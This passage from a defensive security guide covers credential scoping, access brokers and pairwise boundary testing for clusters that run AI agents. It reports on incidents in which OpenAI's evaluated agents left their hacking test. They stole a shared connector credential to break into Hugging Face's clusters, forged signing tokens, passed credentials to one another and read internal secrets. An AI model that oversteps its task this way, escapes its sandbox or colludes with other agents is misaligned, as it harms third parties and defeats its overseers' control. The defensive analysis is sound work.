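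In Hardy's solution, the research agent would send the broker a macaroon for sales.csv, and the broker would use it in place of its own key. The store would then reject a request for customers.csv even if the broker's checks were faulty. However, the research cluster would have to hold a credential, which the broker was meant to prevent. The macaroon can require requests to come from the broker, so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere.

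*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also applies the term to an agent when planted text leads it to use its legitimate authority for an attacker. An agent in the data cluster that fetches files for research agents is also a broker, and a persuasive message might get it to send the wrong file. Ordinary software is better for deciding who may have which file because, although it can have bugs, text cannot persuade it.

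### One broker or one for each cluster

A broker keeps permanent keys away from agents and gives the company one place to record requests, refuse them and end a cluster's access. It can also return part of a file when the store can only grant access to the whole file.

The argument against brokers is that one service holds the authority of many clusters. Thakker warns in his interview with Help Net Security that a proxy concentrates authority instead of removing it. If the broker uses one key for every cluster, the store's log cannot show which cluster asked for a file. The broker can record the requesting agent in its own log, but an intruder who takes over the broker may be able to change that log.

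Separate credentials for each cluster reduce both problems. Suppose ten clusters use the broker, and each needs a different file from the store. The company could give the broker one key to all 100 files, give it ten keys that each open one file, or run ten brokers with one such key each. The table shows how many files an intruder can open.

| What happens | One broker, one key | One broker, ten keys | Ten brokers, one key each |
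|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder controls the research cluster, and the broker works correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The intruder tricks the broker into requesting any file | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone copies one of the broker keys | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| An intruder takes over one broker | 100 | 10 | 1 |

If nothing goes wrong with the broker, the designs are equally safe. If an agent tricks it, ten separate keys give as much protection as ten brokers, because the store releases only files that the research key opens. But the broker must choose the key from the agent's verified identity. If it relies on a cluster name the agent writes in the request, an intruder can name each cluster in turn and get all ten files. The store's own log also shows which cluster's key opened a file.

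Using ten brokers instead of one helps only if an intruder takes over a broker and each broker can fetch only its own cluster's key, as with separate proxies. The brokers probably run the same software, so one flaw might expose them all. A company with few sensitive files may reasonably choose one broker with ten keys, which removes most of the exposure at much lower cost. Companies face the same choice when a broker connects users to whole clusters, as Hugging Face's did, but a key shared across those clusters then exposes everything it opens in each of them.

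## The credential shared across Hugging Face's clusters

Hugging Face managed its Kubernetes clusters through an access broker, and a single credential behind that broker gave administrator access to several of them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on a hacking test inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. They found the credential and used it to enter the clusters. These clusters ran Hugging Face's own services, so the agents were outside intruders.

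Hugging Face followed its short disclosure of 16 July with a technical timeline on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI's technical report covers the same events from the agents' side. The two accounts match on most of the agents' route but differ on how much access the shared credential gave.

### The broker and its connector credential

Suppose an engineer has to inspect a failing program in one of a company's 50 clusters. A broker saves the company from having to give the engineer an account in every cluster. The engineer logs in to the broker, picks a cluster and sends a request, which the broker passes to that cluster's API server. The API server accepts the request because the broker presents a connector credential that the cluster recognises.

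At Hugging Face, several clusters accepted the same connector credential. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a provisioning error had also bound the connector's account to system:masters, a group built into Kubernetes. The API server normally checks each request against the roles an administrator has assigned to the account and refuses anything they don't permit, but it skips this check for members of system:masters and allows all their requests. An administrator therefore can't restrict such an account by editing or deleting its roles.

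The group is useful in emergencies, such as when a mistake in the roles locks out every administrator. A company can keep a credential for this group offline until it needs one. But a connector is in regular use, and at Hugging Face an ordinary service had permission to read the secret that held the connector's credential.

### Which credential opened what

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. The next day, an agent published a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's dataset workers, which process uploaded data, return files containing production credentials. Agents then found a way to run their own code on the workers and eventually ran it on 41 of them.

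Shortly before midnight on 11 July, an agent used a compromised worker's service account token to read the secret that held the connector credential. Around midnight, it used that credential to list the clusters behind the broker. The table lists the main credentials in OpenAI's account.

| Credential | What the agents opened with it |
|---|---|
| Exposed user tokens | User accounts that could write to the platform |
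| Production credentials from dataset workers | Some rows of private datasets |
| Temporary credential of one node | Records of that node and its pod |
| Service account token of one worker | The secret holding the connector credential |
| Connector credential | A list of about 54 Kubernetes destinations, and administrator-equivalent access to a cluster |
| Token-signing material | A private 731 MB file in a user's account, through a forged token |
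| VPN credentials | The internal network, and through it the protected code repositories |
| Source-code authentication key | Private repositories, one of which an agent modified |

The worker's token was important because of the secret it could read, although a reviewer might have considered the token minor because it belonged to a program that processes datasets. The reach procedure includes this token in its starting set. The first round adds the connector credential, and the second adds whatever an intruder can find in the clusters that accept that credential.

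### How many clusters the credential opened

noze reports that the connector credential gave cluster-admin access across several internal clusters. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* likewise describes an escalation to administrator in multiple clusters. The article draws on 510 files that its writers recovered from two public repositories where the agent had stored its working material. However, the statement about administrator access comes in a summary of what the two companies had already published, so it's weak evidence as independent confirmation.

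OpenAI's account is more specific and more limited. OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another, with the host node's files mounted inside it. Such a pod gives its user control of the node. OpenAI also says agents created another pod in "a second connected cluster", using access associated with a compromised dataset worker. It doesn't say that the connector credential was used to create either pod, although both appeared within hours of the credential's first use.

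These accounts are compatible if noze describes what the credential permitted and OpenAI describes what the agents demonstrably did with it. Permitted access matters more for judging confinement, because a different intruder might have used all of it. However, the exact number of clusters the credential could open is unknown. "Several" is imprecise, and the broker's list of 54 destinations may include clusters that are switched off or would refuse the credential. Until someone checks each destination, a cautious analyst would count all 54 as within reach and describe that figure as an upper limit.

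It is also unclear whether the agent could change the connected cluster or only read from it. In its detailed chronology, OpenAI calls the access "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access", but an administrator can normally change things as well as list them. Perhaps the credential had full power and the agent used it only to take an inventory, which would fit membership of system:masters. Or something in the broker may have limited that session to reading. An intruder could have shut down or rebuilt the cluster's services only in the first case.

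The reported times also differ. noze says the connector was used at 22:43 UTC on 11 July, over an hour before OpenAI's "around midnight". OpenAI doesn't give a time zone, and the companies may have recorded different requests, so the gap is no reason to doubt that the connector was used.

OpenAI calculates that the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one worker pod to having administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters. Replacing the connector credential daily might therefore not have stopped them, and even hourly replacement would have done little while they controlled a worker that could read the secret.

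The agents took much less than this access allowed. According to extracts from Hugging Face's timeline in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all containing solutions to hacking challenges. OpenAI says they also downloaded four private code repositories. The agents' goal probably limited the loss more than any boundary between the clusters did. An intruder who wanted to destroy data or demand a ransom would probably have targeted other data.

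### Breadth and power

Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* describes this step of the intrusion as finding "the one credential scoped to everything instead of to one thing". This description covers two errors, and a company can make either one without the other. The credential was too broad, because several clusters accepted it, and too powerful, because it bypassed the permission rules inside each cluster.

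| Connector design (illustration) | What the stolen credential gives |
|---|---|
| One credential for all clusters, in system:masters | Full control of ten clusters |
| One credential for all clusters, with a limited role | Limited access to ten clusters |
| A credential for each cluster, in system:masters | Full control of one cluster |
| A credential for each cluster, with a limited role | Limited access to one cluster |

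If Hugging Face had limited the credential to one cluster without reducing its permissions, the agents would still have had full control of the cluster they were already in, including every secret stored there. They could not have used the credential to enter another cluster, so they would have needed another way to get the administrator access that OpenAI reports in a connected cluster.

The agents also had other routes. noze reports that they recovered a token-signing key from the cluster's secrets, and that they used a VPN key to enrol a compromised node in the company's internal network at 21:23 UTC, 80 minutes before they used the connector. Separate connector credentials would not have closed either route. With full control of the cluster, the agents could also have searched its remaining secrets for keys that worked elsewhere.

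If only the shared connector's power had been corrected, so that its role allowed it just to list programs and read their status, the agents could still have listed the programs on every cluster that accepted it. That would have helped them choose a target, but they could not have used the connector to create a pod or read a secret. The design would still have failed a strict test of confinement, since a credential found in one cluster would have given some access to the others, but the damage would have been much smaller.

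The size of the reduction depends on the role. If a read-only role can read secrets, an intruder can use it to collect keys, then make changes with those keys. Kubernetes' built-in role for viewing a namespace leaves out secrets for this reason.

A limited role may also be impractical for a broker, because engineers use the broker to repair things as well as to inspect them. Kubernetes has a feature called impersonation that avoids this problem. The connector logs in with its own credential and names a particular engineer in the request, and the API server applies that engineer's permissions. An administrator has to restrict whom the connector may impersonate. If it can impersonate any user and any group, it can act as a member of system:masters, and anyone who steals its credential has full control of the cluster.

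A company that can correct only one of the errors immediately has a reason to start with breadth, by limiting each credential to one cluster. That limit holds even if someone later gives the connector too much power in one cluster. With a shared credential, the company has to keep the role narrow in every cluster, and a single mistake gives anyone holding the credential full control of the cluster where it happened. The case for starting with power is stronger when one cluster holds most of the valuable data, because separate credentials do little to protect that data from an intruder who is already in that cluster.

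### A node credential that the API server refused

In the same intrusion, a narrower credential worked as its designers intended. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two OpenAI models involved, took over a dataset worker and obtained the temporary credential of the node hosting that worker. OpenAI reports that this credential let the agent read the records of that node and its pod. The API server refused the agent's attempts to list more of the cluster and to read Kubernetes secrets.

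Kubernetes can restrict a node's account to the objects the node needs to run its own pods. The API server accepted the agent's genuine credential as proof of identity, so the refusals came from the permission rules. The connector's membership of system:masters removed this protection, so the same requests made with the connector credential would not have been refused under those rules.

However, this was one agent's experience, not a controlled comparison. Other agents gained more from similar access. A node has to be able to request service account tokens for the pods it runs, and noze reports that an agent used node credentials to request such tokens. OpenAI describes an agent that combined token requests with access to the program that manages pods on the node to enter a more privileged program and take control of the node. A node credential that cannot read a secret directly may therefore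 still provide a token that can.

The reach of a node credential therefore depends on which pods share the node. If every pod's token has few permissions, the refusals are a nearly complete guide to what the credential can reach. But if one pod's token can read the connector's secret, as the token of Hugging Face's dataset workers could, the node credential leads to the connector in two steps. A narrower role for the workers would have blocked this path, although an intruder who controlled a node might have found another program's token that could read the same secret.

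### Why the case applies to clusters that run agents

An API server handles a request the same way whether it comes from a dataset service or a language model. If a payments cluster accepts a credential that an intruder can find in a research cluster, the research cluster's purpose makes no difference. The errors in the connector didn't depend on the workload either, since a company can set up a broker the same way for clusters that run agents.

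The dataset workers also resembled agents in that they processed material from strangers while holding credentials for internal services. Agents that read web pages, emails or customer files do the same, and they may be easier to take over. The workers ran fixed software, so the intruders had to find flaws in it before they could run commands. Many agents can run commands by design, and hidden instructions in a document may be enough to make one look for credentials. A company may therefore have less time to respond than the 13 hours this intrusion took from its first code execution.

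One of OpenAI's intruding agents posted the 14 user tokens on the agents' message board, and another later took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. A company's own agents might share credentials in the same way if they exceed their task, so the reach calculation should treat agents that can exchange messages as sharing their credentials.

They also kept trying. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions. According to the extracts from its timeline, most of these achieved nothing, but together they covered enough possibilities to find a path that worked. A company therefore shouldn't count on a powerful credential being hard to find.

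When the boundaries of an agent cluster and a Kubernetes cluster differ, the connector credential should be scoped to the agent cluster. If a company's research agents run on three Kubernetes clusters and share all their data, one connector credential for all three may be reasonable. If research and payments agents share one Kubernetes cluster, the connector needs a separate account for each group, with a role limited to that group's namespaces.

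### Replacing the shared credential

Giving the broker a separate connector credential for each cluster fixes the breadth error. An administrator creates a new account in each cluster, gives it only the permissions the broker needs there, and sets the broker to use it only for that cluster. If a cluster has to store a connector credential, it stores only its own, which the other clusters reject.

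The administrator also has to remove the old account's access from every cluster. If Hugging Face moved 50 of the 54 destinations to new credentials but left the old account in place, a thief with the old credential could still get into every cluster that had accepted it, including those with new credentials. The change would look almost complete from the broker's side because nearly all its traffic would use the new credentials.

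Membership of system:masters can make the old credential harder to remove. If the credential is a certificate, the group's name may be written into it, and Kubernetes cannot revoke an individual certificate. The certificate keeps working until it expires or the administrator replaces the authority that signed it, which means issuing new certificates to everything else that depends on that authority. If the membership instead comes from a setting outside the credential, the administrator can delete that setting.

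Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing secrets more widely as a precaution. This makes the agents' copies useless, but it does not by itself give each cluster its own credential. If the broker received one new credential that several clusters accept, the next intruder to find it would have the same access.

The disclosure also reports stricter admission controls, which Kubernetes applies to requests to create or change objects after authorizing the sender. These controls can refuse a privileged pod even when a member of system:masters requests it, so they might have blocked the pods that the agents created in other clusters. They don't apply to read-only requests, so they would not have stopped an intruder from listing a cluster's objects or copying its secrets. If the cluster stores the controls' settings, an intruder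 with full admin rights may also be able to change them before creating a pod.

noze reports another completed change, which was to stop pods from reaching the cloud service that hands out node credentials. That closes one of the agents' routes to a node's identity but has no effect on a connector credential stored as a secret. The extracts from Hugging Face's timeline name narrow trust boundaries and short-lived credentials among the priorities for defenders, without establishing that the company had put them in place everywhere.

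Neither the 16 July disclosure nor noze's article mentions giving each cluster its own connector credential, so this repair is unconfirmed. Confirming it would require evidence that every cluster rejects the old credential and that each new one fails at every cluster except its own.

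## How shared services and stored secrets lead across clusters

Separate connector credentials would close the path the intruders used at Hugging Face, but would not remove every connection between clusters. Two clusters may download software from the same repository, or one may leave a key in storage that the other can read. Both may trust tokens signed with a key that an intruder has copied, or rely on the same outside supplier. Together, incidents at OpenAI, an unnamed AWS customer and the software company Salesloft involved all four routes.

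### A service that every cluster uses

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI trained and evaluated models in isolated containers, many of which had no direct internet access. Agents in the containers still needed software packages, so the containers downloaded them from a repository that OpenAI hosted with a product called Artifactory, instead of from public registries. The containers were smaller than agent clusters, but the repository connected them as it would connect clusters.

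Many workloads used the same repository credential by design. OpenAI found that in May, agents in separate runs used it to leave files for one another without exploiting any flaw. Agents also passed credentials to one another through the repository. In late June, they used the shared credential and the repository's faulty signature check to gain administrator access. By the end of 4 July, their activity had made the repository unavailable.

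On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the functions that contained the flaw and restricted the requests agents could make. The rebuilt repository came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and around midday it blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached a public bug-tracking site through the repository.

Removing the shared credential did not close the route, because agents could still send requests to the repository and another flaw let them use its internet connection. The repository had become a confused deputy, using its network access for callers who had none. It also issued tokens to anonymous callers, and on 9 July some of these tokens were valid for a year. The repairs had some effect, since OpenAI reports that later attempts to turn this anonymous access into administrator access failed.

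A separate firewall that let the repository connect only to approved package registries would have blocked the route to the bug-tracking site, regardless of which flaw the agents found. In a stricter design, one machine downloads approved packages and copies them to a repository with no internet connection. This also protects against misuse of the registries themselves, where anyone can publish. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment.

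A shared repository can also carry an intruder's software into other clusters. On 9 July, an agent replaced the repository's stored copy of a trusted container image with its own image. Any workload that requested the trusted image afterwards could have received and run the agent's version, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The intruder does not need a credential for the other cluster, because that cluster downloads the software with its own valid credential and runs it with access to whatever other credentials are there.

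Suppose the four clusters in the reach example, with three resources each, share only a package repository. If nobody in the clusters can change its contents, an intruder in cluster A can reach A's three resources and the repository, four in all. If the intruder can replace a package that all four clusters run, the intruder can reach all 13 resources. Separate repositories would prevent this. An easier protection is for each cluster to keep a list of fingerprints of approved packages, stored where the repository cannot change it, and run only packages that match it.

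### A key in a file that another cluster can read

In the reach example, someone had left cluster D's key in a store that clusters A and B could read. *SCARLETEEL* (Pellitteri, 2023) describes a real intrusion, found by the cloud security company Sysdig at one of its customers, that involved a similar mistake. An intruder broke into a public-facing service in a Kubernetes cluster on AWS and started mining cryptocurrency there, while also searching for credentials and obtaining the temporary credential of the node's role.

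The customer had meant this role to read only one storage bucket, but its permissions covered everything in the AWS account. The intruder read more than a terabyte of data, stole proprietary software and found more credentials. The data included a state file from Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from written instructions and records what it has created. The file contained a plain-text key to a second AWS account.

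The intruder tried to list the second account's resources with this key, but every attempt failed because the key had very few permissions. The only request that worked returned the caller's identity, which AWS allows by default. The reach procedure would add the key to the set of credentials but would not add any of the second account's resources to the intruder's reach.

The customer had let the first role read more than its intended bucket, so the intruder could use it to read a state file stored elsewhere. The second key was suitably narrow. If it had been as broad as the first role, the intruder could have repeated the theft in the second account.

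Multifactor login would probably have made little difference. Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, says in Dark Reading's *Pernicious Permissions* that the accounts existed for automation, so no person was expected to log in to them. He says the unusual number of requests, especially from roles that should not have been making them, revealed the intruder. Narrow permissions can also help with detection, because an intruder who explores the system will produce a series of refused requests.

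The evidence for the exact path is incomplete because the customer had not turned on logging for individual stored files and the intruder disabled some of the other logs. Investigators found the key by searching the data themselves. Pellitteri reasonably concludes that the intruder found it there too, since AWS recorded suspicious activity in the second account.

The surest way to close this route is to keep permanent keys out of files, but tools can make unexpected copies of the keys. Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, warns that credentials written directly into the settings for Terraform's state storage also end up in its working directory and plan files. Workload identity federation avoids this problem for cloud access. State files can still contain other secrets, such as database passwords, so only the programs that need a state file should be able to read it.

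Leaving keys in shared files and relying on the keys' narrow permissions would be risky, because a mistake in those permissions could give an intruder more access than intended. In a later attack by the same intruder, described by the Cloud Security Alliance, a customer's mistake in one AWS policy allowed the intruder to gain full administrator access.

### A signing key that outlasts the intrusion

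On 13 July, agents at OpenAI exploited another flaw to take control of the rebuilt repository. They copied the private key it used to sign administrator tokens, made their own token, and used that token to list the repository's users, groups and permissions. OpenAI learned of the theft only after a security alert on 19 July led it to investigate.

On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different internal model, used the key again. According to OpenAI, they found the encrypted key in a part of the repository that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left it there with the means to decrypt it and the code for making tokens. The later agents decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which the repository accepted. They did not need to repeat the original break-in or find an account the earlier agents had left behind.

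In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Deleting accounts does not keep out someone with the signing key, so a company in this position also has to replace the key.

Keeping the key in hardware or in a separate signing service would have prevented agents from leaving a copy for others. Agents that controlled the repository on 13 July might still have obtained an administrator token with a distant expiry date and left that behind, so the signer would also have to reject requests for powerful tokens with long lifetimes. Ending anonymous access would have helped, but any agent with ordinary permission to read that part of the repository could still have found the key.

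The forged token gave administrator access to one service. That same day, agents gained administrator control of a Kubernetes cluster and obtained tokens for OpenAI's secret store, its cloud identity service and the platform that builds and tests its software. They read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points that may have exposed a small part of the internal research infrastructure to the internet.

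It is unclear how much of this access came from the signing key. In another evaluation that day, agents used a known operating-system flaw to escape from one of the repository's containers and take over the machine running it. OpenAI describes both events before the wider compromise, but does not say in its timeline which evaluation each later step came from.

However the agents got in, the credentials they found gave them too much access. A build platform may need many secrets because it installs many systems, but it can use a separate credential for each job, so that an intruder who took one would get only that job's secrets. An intruder with administrator control of the cluster might still get the credentials of other jobs running there, so the company would also have to run jobs for unrelated systems on separate clusters.

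### A supplier with access to many customers

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. These companies connect Drift to their other systems, such as Salesforce, where many of them keep customer records and support requests. Drift holds tokens that let it access those systems.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the security firm Mandiant's investigation into a theft of these tokens. An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for customers' systems. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used them between 8 and 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

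Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". This is the number exposed to the theft, and fewer may have lost data.

The tokens belonged to separate customers, so an intruder who breached one customer could not have used that customer's token to open another's records. The exposure was wide because Drift held all the tokens in one environment, just as a single broker would hold a separate key for each cluster.

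The scope of the tokens did limit the damage in one respect. Some of them connected Drift to email in Google Workspace, and Larsen and colleagues report that these gave access only to accounts that customers had specifically linked to Drift, not other accounts in the same organisation. The intruder accessed email from very few accounts.

The Salesforce tokens exposed more, including the text of customer support cases at Cloudflare, an internet services company that used Drift on its website. Cloudflare (2025) found that the intruder had copied this text in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the copied text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. Without that replacement, the theft could have spread to Cloudflare's customers, including some that had never used Drift.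 A website chat agent probably does not need to read the text of every support case, so narrower permissions might have kept the intruder from getting these tokens.

The same theft failed at Okta, an identity company that also used Drift, because Okta accepted connections to its Salesforce account only from approved addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried to open the account with a stolen Drift token from an unapproved address.

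Okta has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells access controls, but Salesloft's information supports the explanation. Clari/Salesloft published the IP addresses that Drift's requests should come from and a separate list of the intruder's known addresses. If every customer had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses, requests from the intruder's addresses would have failed.

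Many companies had no such rule. CyberScoop explains that setting one up is often slow manual work that requires help from every supplier involved. Okta adds that many online services do not offer the option. The rule also does not stop an intruder who sends requests from an approved address. This intruder had been inside Drift's AWS environment and might have been able to do so from there, but apparently did not.

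Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes a similar theft two months later from Gainsight, another supplier with access to its customers' Salesforce accounts. The theft exposed tokens for more than 200 organisations. Okta also used Gainsight and again reports that its controls protected it. Okta recommends limiting tokens by network address and by the program that received them. The second limit, known as sender-constraining, would have helped only if Gainsight had kept the matching private keys out of the thief's reach.

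Suppose a company's research and payments clusters both connect to an agent service run by one outside supplier. Giving the service a separate token for each cluster keeps research agents from using the payments token, but an intruder at the supplier can take both. The company can reduce this risk by using different suppliers for the two clusters, or by not connecting the payments cluster. If it needs both connections, it can accept each token only from the supplier's network addresses and limit it to the records the service uses.

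### Which failures were failures of scope

One way to sort these failures is to ask whether the intruder could still have crossed between clusters if every credential had given access only to what its holder needed. The answers in the table are judgements, since nobody has rerun the incidents with different permissions.

| Failure | Would narrower credentials have prevented it? | Control that would have closed the route |
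|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents left files for one another with the shared credential | Probably, if the credential had allowed only downloads | Download-only access, or a separate repository for each group |
| Agents reached the internet through OpenAI's rebuilt repository | No, because they used the repository's own connection | A firewall limiting where the repository can connect |
| The SCARLETEEL intruder read a state file holding another account's key | Yes, if the file was outside the role's intended bucket | A role limited to that bucket, and no permanent keys in files |
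| Agents reused the repository's signing key | No, because its holder can choose the permissions in a new token | A key that cannot be copied, and replacement of the stolen key |
| Agents read 956 of OpenAI's secrets | Probably most of it | Separate credentials for each job |
| An intruder took many customers' tokens from Drift | No, because Drift needed a token for each customer | Rules that accept each token only from Drift's addresses |
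| Stolen Drift tokens exposed Cloudflare's support cases | Probably, if Drift did not need to read them | Permission to read only the records Drift uses |

The repository credential was shared too widely, but separate credentials with the same permissions would not have kept the groups apart. Each agent could still have left files for the others, and might still have exploited the faulty signature check. Separate credentials would mainly have provided a clearer record of which workload did what. OpenAI would also have had to restrict each credential's permissions or give the groups different repositories.

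A company can find many failures of scope by calculating each cluster's reach, because the excess permissions appear in the configuration. To find the others, it must also start the calculation from each shared service. For a package repository, the starting set includes the repository's signing key, the credentials on its machines and the credentials of every cluster that runs its software without checking it. For an outside supplier, whose systems the company usually cannot inspect, the starting set includes every token the company has given that supplier. If the result contains resources from both the research and payments clusters, one compromised service can expose both, even if neither cluster accepts the other's credentials.

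## Choosing cluster size, testing the boundary and revoking access

A company has to decide how many agents to put in each cluster. If all the agents in a cluster use the same credential, smaller clusters mean that fewer agents share each credential, but the company has more scopes to manage. A scope is the set of resources that one credential opens.

| Agents in each cluster | Agents sharing each credential | Separate scopes |
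|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

### Narrow and wide scopes

If a cluster of 100 agents shares one credential, a thief who copies it gets the access of all 100. Giving each agent its own credential limits the thief to one agent's access. It also makes logs clearer and lets the company revoke one agent's credential without stopping the other 99.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends giving each agent a separate identity with its own keys or certificates. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guidance with the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies warn that intruders can steal keys when organisations protect them poorly, share them across several agents or never change them.

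The permissions have to be narrow too, since 100 separate keys that each open the whole document store would not limit what a thief can read.

One reason to prefer wider scopes is that every scope needs a rule listing its permissions, and people make mistakes in rules. Suppose 1,000 agents are divided evenly among scopes, and each rule independently has a 1 percent chance of being too broad. The chance of at least one faulty rule is about 10 percent with ten scopes (1 − 0.99¹⁰), 63 percent with 100, and almost 100 percent with 1,000. But the expected number of agents with excess permissions is ten in every design, because a faulty rule for a cluster of 100 affects all 100 agents. An intruder who takes over one agent at random therefore has the same 1 percent chance of finding excess access. More scopes help an intruder who can try many agents, for instance by hiding instructions in a web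 page that all of them read.

The share of faulty rules probably rises with the number of scopes, because few people would review 1,000 rules as carefully as ten. The company can generate its rules from a few templates, which makes review easier, but a mistake in a template appears in every scope that uses it.

Wider scopes also make cooperation easier. If agents work in teams of ten, a whole team fits inside a cluster of ten or 100. With single-agent clusters, each agent needs permission to use the resources of its nine teammates, which makes 9,000 permissions for 1,000 agents. Single-agent clusters may add little protection, since an agent that does whatever its teammates ask can give them its data anyway.

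A credential for a single task is narrower still, because it limits when an agent can act as well as what it can do. A research agent might get permission to write to the document store only while it saves a report. If it tries to follow hidden instructions an hour earlier, it won't have permission to write to the store. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete and, for high-impact actions, credentials issued only when they are needed.

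If each of the 1,000 agents performs 20 tasks a day, the company needs 20,000 task credentials a day. An issuer can create them automatically, but someone other than the agent still has to decide what each kind of task requires.

A company can combine the three levels. With 1,000 agents in ten clusters, it could run one issuer behind each cluster's network boundary and have that issuer give each agent its own identity. It could reserve task credentials for dangerous actions, such as preparing a transfer. If a task rule is too permissive, the cluster boundary still limits the damage. People would have to maintain ten boundaries, and software would manage the 1,000 identities.

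Cluster boundaries should separate agents that need different data, and should keep agents that read material from less trusted sources apart from the rest. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an intruder takes over a scheduling component in a customer support system and moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because nothing separates them. Dividing the support agents into clusters of ten would not have helped if one of those clusters also contained a billing agent.

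### Testing every pair of clusters

To test the boundaries, a company can present each cluster's credential to every other cluster and check that the other cluster refuses it. With n clusters, this takes n(n − 1) tests, because each pair needs testing in both directions. Cluster A may reject B's credential while B accepts A's. Hugging Face's broker has 54 destinations behind it, and testing that many clusters would take 2,862 tests.

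A refusal is meaningful only if the credential works in its own cluster. An expired credential fails everywhere, so a company that tested 54 expired credentials would get 2,862 refusals without learning whether the clusters reject each other's valid credentials. The company therefore needs 54 more requests to confirm that each cluster accepts its own credential. It should also count a timeout as an incomplete test, because a firewall may have blocked the connection before the cluster could check the credential. In that case, the company needs to repeat the request from somewhere that can reach the cluster.

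The result of a test also depends on which request is sent, since a cluster might refuse to let a foreign credential list its programs but allow it to create one. Testers can safely check deletion and other destructive operations because Kubernetes can report whether an account has permission for an operation without performing it.

A grid of the results, with a row for each credential and a column for each cluster, helps to find the cause of a failure. A row full of acceptances suggests that the credential is too broad, while a column full of them suggests that the cluster lets anyone in, perhaps because someone has turned off its authentication. If five clusters share one credential, only the 20 tests between them fail.

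At ten requests a second, 2,862 tests take less than five minutes. Testing 1,000 single-agent clusters the same way requires 999,000 tests and takes almost 28 hours, which is another drawback of narrow scopes. When the company adds a 55th cluster, it needs to run only 108 new tests, 54 in each direction.

A safer way to test the boundary is to run a small testing program in each cluster, with only that cluster's credential. Each program sends requests to the other clusters and reports the results, but never its credential, to a central service. A single central testing program would need a credential from every cluster, so an intruder who took it over could enter all of them.

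Even if every test ends in a refusal, the tests can miss a route that uses several credentials. The four clusters in the reach example would pass all 12 tests, but an intruder in A could take D's key from the secret store and use it to enter D. The reach procedure finds this route if the company's records include the store and its contents. The tests also do not cover a token copied from D and used from A, so the company should try D's credential from A's network.

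The company needs to repeat the tests after any change to an issuer, a role, a network route or a shared service. An administrator who makes one cluster trust another's issuer during a migration can invalidate the previous day's results. Running the tests every night as well would catch changes that nobody recorded.

OpenAI plans to test its research environments more broadly, covering software components, supporting services and configuration. Its existing security teams are making initial assessments, and it is working towards continuous red teaming, in which AI agents play the attacker. It is also adding programs that regularly check whether controls work, and decoys that raise an alert when an intruder touches them. A decoy might be a key that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it reveals that someone has been searching for credentials.

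An attacking agent allowed to use whatever it finds can discover the route through the secret store, which the pairwise test cannot detect. But the agent can miss a route by looking in the wrong places. The pairwise test is narrower but covers every pair, so a company has reason to run both. OpenAI has described its plans but not their results, and ASD's ACSC and its partners caution that methods for evaluating the security of agents are still immature and can overlook critical problems.

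### Revoking a compromised cluster's access

If the company discovers an intruder in its research cluster, responders first need to stop the cluster's issuer from creating new credentials and stop cloud services from exchanging old credentials for new ones. Otherwise the intruder can replace each credential as soon as responders revoke it. Deleting a pod may not be enough, because Kubernetes, if configured to keep the program running, will start a replacement pod with a new token.

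Agents can also start other agents, which may have their own credentials. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key not in it. During an incident, responders could then remove all the research cluster's entries at once, including those of agents that other agents had started.

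Next, the responders invalidate the existing credentials. A service that looks up each credential in a central list can reject it immediately, but one that checks only signatures needs a list of revoked tokens, or it will accept them until they expire. The responders should also close open connections, because a database may check a credential only when a program connects. Similarly, an agent in the agencies' support scenario relies on permission decisions stored at start-up instead of checking each request, so revocation has no effect until it checks again.

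If the intruder could have copied a signing key, the responders have to replace it before they issue new credentials, or they would have to reissue them all once they changed the key. They should create the new key on a machine the intruder has not touched. Services often store a copy of an issuer's public keys, so removing the old key from the issuer's published list may not take effect at once. A service that updates its copy every six hours could accept forged tokens for up to six more hours unless the responders make it update sooner.

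The search for copies should cover logs, shared files, backups and messages between agents. OpenAI's agents left a stolen signing key in a repository, where other agents found it days later. The responders also need to replace any credential outside the research cluster that the intruder could have reached, such as another cluster's key in a shared store. The reach procedure lists these credentials, and the responders should replace them without waiting for evidence that someone used them.

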